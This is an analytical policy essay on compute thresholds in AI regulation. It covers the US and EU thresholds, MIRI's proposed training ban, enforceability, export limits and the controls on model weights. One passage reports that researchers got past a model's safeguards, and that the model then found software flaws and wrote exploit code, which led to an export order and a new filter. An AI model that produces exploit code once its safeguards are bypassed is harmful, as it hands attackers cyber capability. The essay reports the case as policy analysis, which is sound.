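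One argument for a low cutoff is that a limit that is too loose is harder to correct than one that is too strict. A government can raise a limit that proves too strict, although some benefits will have been lost in the meantime. If the limit is too loose and a developer trains a dangerous model, lowering the limit does not remove the model. *The Closing Window* points out that even a country that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it, since the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. The difficulty of undoing this mistake makes H larger, but doesn't determine by how much.

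The cost of tightening may also rise as the cutoff falls, because a lower limit affects more companies. If H is 100 times b near the frontier but only 10 times b near 10^25 FLOP, the best cutoff in the example is close to 10^24.9 rather than 10^23.2.

### How lawmakers chose 10^26 and 10^25

The best-known thresholds in law did not come from a calculation like this. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. According to TIME, an official said the threshold would miss existing models but probably capture the next generation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable public model, used about a fifth as much compute in training. Another official told reporters the order was "primarily forward-looking", according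 to CIO Dive.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order used a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for such models, because researchers have not established scaling laws for specialized biological tools and data quality matters much more for them.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California still uses its threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047, a state bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that exceeded this threshold and cost at least $100 million. Its successor, SB 53, uses the same threshold and counts fine-tuning towards the total.

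The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that the threshold would cover more companies than regulators expected. He reasoned that very few American companies had spent $100 million on one run, but many had spent more than $10 million.

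The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk. A threshold based on the size of the leading models predicts that a model is among the most advanced, which is weaker evidence that it can do something specific and dangerous.

The EU rule reduces the harm from a threshold that is too low or too high. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The presumption of systemic risk therefore burdens the developer of a harmless model much less than a ban would.

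The illustrative distribution gives a common scale for comparing these thresholds with the much lower ones MIRI proposed in 2025. The last column gives the ratio of H to b at which each number would be the best cutoff.

| Rule | Cutoff (FLOP) | What it triggers | Chance that this much is enough | H divided by b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023; California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Mainly disclosure | 25% | 5 |
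| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | 9% | 9 |
| MIRI's upper threshold | 10^24 | A ban | 2% | 28 |
| MIRI's lower threshold | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 0.04% | 970 |

We can't infer from these ratios what the lawmakers or MIRI believed, since they were concerned with different dangers and had different forecasts. But the order of the rules is odd, because disclosure burdens a developer far less than a ban. With the same forecast and the same H, a disclosure rule should therefore have the lower cutoff. MIRI's own two thresholds follow this order, but the American rules require disclosure at 100 times the compute at which MIRI would prohibit training.

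### Above, at or below the frontier

Heim and Koessler describe setting a threshold above, at or below the frontier, meaning the level of the most advanced models. A threshold above the frontier applies only to models larger than any trained so far, since these may have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen. It burdens very few companies but can miss dangerous models that already exist. A threshold at the frontier also covers today's leading models, so governments can check what developers report about them. A threshold below the frontier gives the largest margin of safety but is the most likely to cover harmless models.

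A 2024 paper placed the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, with the US order's threshold above it and the EU threshold at its lower edge. Neither description fits today. If the largest training runs have kept growing 4.4-fold a year since Grok-3, they now use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 15 times the US threshold and 150 times the EU one.

The frontier is useful in choosing a cutoff mainly because researchers can test models up to that size, while they can only forecast the abilities of larger ones. If tests have convincingly shown that the leading models lack an ability, a cutoff at or just above the frontier may be reasonable for a short time. If the leading models already have the ability, as with unaided network attacks, a cutoff at the frontier is too high to stop others from gaining it.

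Tests of current models can miss capabilities that later post-training will add. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for this with a safety buffer of about one order of magnitude. They expected post-training improvements to be limited and not to let a model skip several generations of compute. But because inference can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 10 to 100, one order of magnitude looks like the minimum.

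A single threshold can also be too low for some models and too high for others. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that some large models above a threshold may prove harmless, while distillation, better methods and inference make smaller ones dangerous. Raising or lowering the threshold would reduce one of these errors and worsen the other.

### The case for banning training above 10^24 FLOP

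Proposed international treaties set much lower thresholds than existing laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists suggested thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is among the most detailed. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list.

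The agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so H is close to the largest value anyone could assign. MIRI argues that because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires, the world should brake hard, like a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead.

One objection is that the ban covers models already known to be useful. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, so a company could not train a new model at either scale. MIRI regarded even the leading models of 2025, which were much larger, as not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

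People could keep using every model trained before the agreement, so the ban would deprive them of better future models rather than current ones. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these had public weights, and Scher and colleagues considered it infeasible to stop people from using them. Developers could also continue to adapt existing models with up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training.

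The agreement also allows exceptions for activities such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, in some cases above 10^24 FLOP. These exceptions would protect specialized tools, but they would help less with Horowitz's cancer example if the cure depends on general scientific ability, because the agreement is designed to limit general ability.

MIRI's best reply is that a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model by the time the agreement took effect, which it expected to be one or two years after publication. Suppose the largest models known to be safe in 2025 took 10^26 FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match them fell tenfold a year for two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP could then do so. If it fell threefold a year, matching them would take about 10^25 FLOP, and Heim and Koessler's buffer for post-training would lower the cutoff to about 10^24.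 A cutoff of 10^24 FLOP is therefore defensible without assuming that the models of 2025 were dangerous.

This reasoning holds only if progress in methods stops once the ban begins, because otherwise any fixed cutoff becomes too high. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on more capable general AI. They note that the transformer design alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, and that another such jump might come with little warning. The research restrictions would have large downsides, which an estimate of b for the training ban alone leaves out.

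Uncertainty about how much compute is needed is a reason for caution, but a weaker reason for setting the threshold at 10^24 in particular, because it would support 10^23 or 10^22 equally well. MIRI says that it isn't committed to 10^24 and accepts that the threshold is a gamble, since superintelligence might need less compute.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash took only about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, and its reasoning results support MIRI's expectation that models near its threshold would become much more capable. But they also make the ban a greater sacrifice, because a run of that size can now produce a more useful model.

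### The lowest cutoff a government can enforce

A lower cutoff helps only if someone can detect violations. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose requiring any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A hidden group of 100 would need less than four months, and Scher and colleagues concede that groups smaller than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

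*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the cutoff below which the policy stops working. The paper divides enforcement into controlling new chips, monitoring known facilities and finding hidden ones, and concludes that finding hidden facilities fails first. Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, 30 times MIRI's limit. Finding smaller data centers would depend on sales records, informants and inspections. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and the other 4.5 million could supply many hidden facilities.

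A reader of MIRI's forum post argued that if superintelligence needed only 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, nobody could enforce a compute limit, so a plan should not depend on one. The decision rule leads to the same conclusion, because lowering the cutoff past the lowest enforceable level still burdens people who obey but no longer reduces the chance that a determined violator succeeds.

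### Applying the rule to exports

An export limit has a lower bound like the one in the supercomputer study, set by the compute a country can obtain anyway. In the illustrative distribution, the 5 percent cutoff of 3 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 1,100 H100s (17 million TPP) running for 90 days. The November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP for one data center allows 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which has a 4 percent chance of being enough for the critical capability. Over a full year, the chance is 9 percent.

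Those figures are not reassuring, because a Chinese developer is not limited to one such data center. If one developer had all the chips that Chinese companies already use for training, it could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. In the example, that amount has a 40 percent chance of being enough, and no limit on future sales can reduce that chance to 5 percent.

It is therefore better to judge an export limit by the delay it is expected to cause. If supply doubles and the requirement falls to a third each year, a tenfold cut in supply causes a delay of at most about 15 months. The expected delay for that developer is about 11 months, because the distribution includes requirements so low that the cut causes little or no delay.

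If the median were 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^27, the expected delay would fall to between three and four months. A hundredfold error in the forecast therefore changes the expected delay only about threefold, but it would shift a cutoff chosen for a 5 percent risk by a factor of 100. An official can reasonably use an uncertain forecast to decide whether several months' delay is worth the cost of cutting supply. The same forecast gives much weaker support for treating a particular number of FLOP as safe.

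## Keeping the limit current, and whether compute should trigger it

Any limit on compute goes out of date, because methods improve and the largest training runs keep growing. Officials have to lower the limit over time if they want to hold a country below a fixed level of danger, but they can let it rise with the frontier if they want to preserve a lead.

Suppose four limits all start at 10^26 FLOP, when the largest training run uses 10^27. Each year, the compute needed for any given ability falls by two-thirds and the largest run grows 4.4-fold.

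| Design | What it protects | Limit after two years (FLOP) | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | A danger level, at first | 10^26 | Better methods bring the danger below it |
| Lowered as methods improve | A danger level | 1.1 × 10^25 | It covers ever more developers and becomes unenforceable |
| One-tenth of the largest run | A lead | 1.9 × 10^27 | It rises past abilities that are still dangerous |
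| Level of the best open-weight model | A lead over what anyone can download | Depends on releases | One dangerous release removes the protection |

A fixed number is the easiest kind of limit to write and follow. Examples are California's threshold of 10^26 operations and the limit of 12 million TPP for data centers that serve Chinese companies. If methods improve tenfold a year, BIS would have to cut the TPP limit to 1.2 million (about 76 H100s) within a year to keep it equally strict.

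A compute limit must fall as methods improve to keep protecting against the same danger. Officials can review the limit every year, or they can announce reductions in advance that take effect unless they intervene. An advance schedule depends on a forecast of progress. If the forecast assumes a threefold improvement each year and the true rate is tenfold, the limit will be about 11 times too high after two years. A falling limit stops working once it reaches the amount of compute the restricted country already has, or the lowest level that inspectors can enforce.

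In the example, the limit tied to the largest training run becomes 174 times as high as the limit that falls as methods improve. It then allows a run equivalent to 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP with the original methods, so it no longer prevents the original danger. One developer can raise the limit for everyone with a single very large run, and regulators have to find out how large that run was. The cap on H200 sales to China similarly rises with American demand.

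The argument for setting the limit at the best open-weight model is that a rival who can download that model loses nothing when a weaker one is withheld. The 1995 supercomputer study used the same reasoning to set its floor. But a foreign developer can raise such a limit by releasing a stronger model, whether or not that model is dangerous. The limit also suits model exports better than chip exports, because a country that can download a strong model has less need to train one but still needs chips to run many copies.

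Officials would also have to test each new open-weight model quickly, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models is narrowing, so such a limit could soon exempt most closed models.

### How many models a threshold covers

The design also determines how many models regulators have to deal with. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that number from data on 296 notable models released between 2017 and 2023.

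The projection starts with the total compute used for AI. One source implied that this total grows 3.4-fold a year, and another implied 6.3-fold. Giving the lower figure three times the weight produces a rate of about 4.1-fold. The projection assumes that 40 percent of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90 percent. They also had to assume what share the largest run would take, which had mostly been between 10 and 50 percent. The results were:

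| Threshold (FLOP) | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

A threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would cover a steadier number of new models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year and a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. This is because, under the projection method, models a tenth as large together receive about a tenth as much compute, so each order of magnitude contains about the same number of models. At 15 models per order of magnitude, growth at the frontier raises the number of new models above a fixed threshold by about 10 each year. If officials also lower the threshold to a third of its previous level each year, the annual increase is about 17.

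An actual count for 2026 would test the forecast, but few leading developers disclose enough for a count. The figure of 15 models per order of magnitude allows a rough comparison. If the largest runs reached 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025 and 1.5 × 10^27 a year later, about 8 new models would have exceeded 10^26 in 2025 and 18 in 2026. The total, 26, is close to the 30 that Epoch AI projects for the start of 2027. But both projections rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weak evidence for the forecast.

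Even a careful count would be uncertain. By the usual formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training falls just short of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and its post-training, whose compute is unknown, may have pushed the total over. Kumar and Manning expected their medians to be too low, especially for smaller models, because the database includes only notable models. But some of the models they counted would be available only in countries where the American and European rules don't apply.

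### The control on model weights above 10^26 operations

The United States has tried to control exports of finished models twice, first by training compute and then by name. The Diffusion Framework of January 2025 added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the list of controlled items under ECCN 4E091, as Faegre Drinker explains. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, with exceptions for companies from the United States and allied countries that stored them securely.

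The control also covered the weights of models trained in foreign data centers that used controlled chips, including models that a developer had since fine-tuned, according to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). In the same text, BIS warned cloud companies that training such a model for a customer from outside the allied group could make them accomplices to an illegal export.

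BIS argued that advanced models could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons and support powerful cyberattacks. It also wanted to reduce the risk of theft, which it thought might be greatest at the "constantly advancing frontier". The first concern calls for a limit that falls as methods improve, while the second calls for one that rises with the largest training runs, so a threshold of 10^26 could serve both only for a short time.

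BIS allowed for one kind of change by exempting open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, and AGORA describes the compute threshold as adjustable. Such an adjustment has to compare models' ability rather than their training compute. Kimi K3's pre-training took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP by Cunningham's estimate, so a threshold tied to the compute of open-weight models would still not have needed to rise above 10^26. Yet a closed model with Grok-3's training compute and ability would have needed a licence, even though anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores higher.

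Companies never had to comply with the framework, so it offers no evidence of how well a compute threshold for model weights would work. The compliance date was May 15, 2025, according to GAO, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the framework. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the department as saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The text stayed in the regulations, and Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO that November whether the announcement itself counted as a rule. BIS formally removed ECCN 4E091 on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

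### The June 2026 order on Mythos and Fable

The second attempt began on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards for general use, and offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

The Commerce Department's letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against diverting goods to foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground odd because that rule concerns only certain countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners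 from every country.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Using their method, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Accounts differ on how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

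Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the report, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. If the claim is right, the test revealed a gap in the safeguards but did not show that the gap gave users any ability they lacked. The government could still reasonably worry that a similar method might give users access to the much greater abilities that the safeguards were blocking.

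The government published no test result that would settle the matter. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reports. He said that CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, does such assessments, and that other departments had not reviewed the order. Other developers therefore couldn't tell what test result would lead to a similar letter. A bipartisan group of House members asked the administration that question, according to Duncan (2026).

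The order worked quickly but imprecisely. Because Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the Commerce Secretary to lift the restrictions, according to the trade outlet Cyber Security News. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

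Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, after the Commerce Secretary decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases future models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the department reserved the right to require licences again. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also stops more harmless requests than before. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan,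 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without an order, limiting GPT-5.6 at first to vetted partners at the government's request.

The order's legality is doubtful. BIS had long advised that using software remotely does not count as an export. Users of Fable 5 send questions and receive answers but never see the weights, so Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to say that Anthropic released the technology. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Even if ECCN 4E091 had been in force, it would not have stopped the use that worried the government.

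A developer could have told in advance whether a model exceeded the limit of 10^26 operations, but compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. The June order was based on something a model had done, but it gave no standard that anyone else could apply. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria for the models that concern it, which would make a capability-based control more predictable.

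### The dispute over compute as a trigger

Critics of compute thresholds want governments to look at what models can do and how people use them. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made this case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarizes her paper for policymakers, compares compute thresholds with established ones such as low birth weight, which doctors use because strong evidence links it directly to harm. No such evidence links a particular amount of training compute to harm.

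Cohere argues that a model's ability depends not only on compute but also on its design, the quality of its data and the work developers do after training, and that its risk depends on the setting where people use it. A compute threshold may therefore burden a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one, and developers may arrange their training to stay below it. Cohere recommends using other measures instead of compute or alongside it, clarifying the rules for counting operations, and changing thresholds over time.

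One of Cohere's main examples is a good argument against a fixed compute threshold, but a less convincing one against a threshold that officials lower as methods improve. The company notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual formula, Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Falcon also came out seven months earlier, so better methods could explain much of the difference.

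Defenders of compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, accept that compute is a crude measure and want it only as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* takes the same position and argues that the alternatives are worse. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be expensive and would hurt small companies most. Other proposed filters, such as the number of users, can often be measured only after release, too late to prevent harm. The article suggests that if models like OpenAI's o1 gain more from reasoning than from training, thresholds could also count reinforcement learning or inference compute, or include a clause for models with similar abilities.

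The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both want to assess models directly at some stage. The defence of compute limits depends on the claim that new dangers appear first in the models with the most training compute. This is plausible for the cyber milestones of 2026, which closed models from leading developers reached first. But nobody outside those companies knows how much compute the models used.

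The claim is less useful for export control because a restricted country usually reaches an ability after the leaders do, with better methods and less compute than the first model needed. A filter designed to catch the first dangerous model can miss the later models that an export limit is meant to delay. Transformer sets aside whether thresholds should eventually fall for this reason, but anyone setting an export limit has to answer that question.

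### Why capability tests come too late for chips

A capability test can govern exports of a finished model because the model can be tested while its developer still controls it. The government can ask for a test before release, require a licence if the result is bad, and drop the licence requirement once the developer fixes the problem. This works only while the weights are private, so a control on open-weight models would have to apply before the weights are released.

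A chip, by contrast, goes abroad before the models it will help train exist. The buyer may use it for several years to train many models, and does not have to let the exporting government test any of them.

Testing American models gives some warning, but probably not enough. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months. If a Chinese developer needs three months for the main training run and two for post-training, it has to start about two months after the leading model's release. A new chip limit would have to take effect within those two months to affect that run, and the developer would still keep every chip it already had. By comparison, the November 2026 rule gave data centers already above its limit 90 days just to obtain a licence.

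Earlier tests would help a little. According to S&P Global, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Testing a model 30 days before release would extend the warning in this example from two months to three.

Rented chips offer more flexibility than sold ones, because the data center keeps them and can stop serving a customer. A government could license rented capacity on condition that the customer submits its models for testing, and end the license if a test shows a dangerous ability. It can't do this with chips it lets a company buy, so it has to set the limit for those from a forecast and use later test results to revise the limit for the next shipment.
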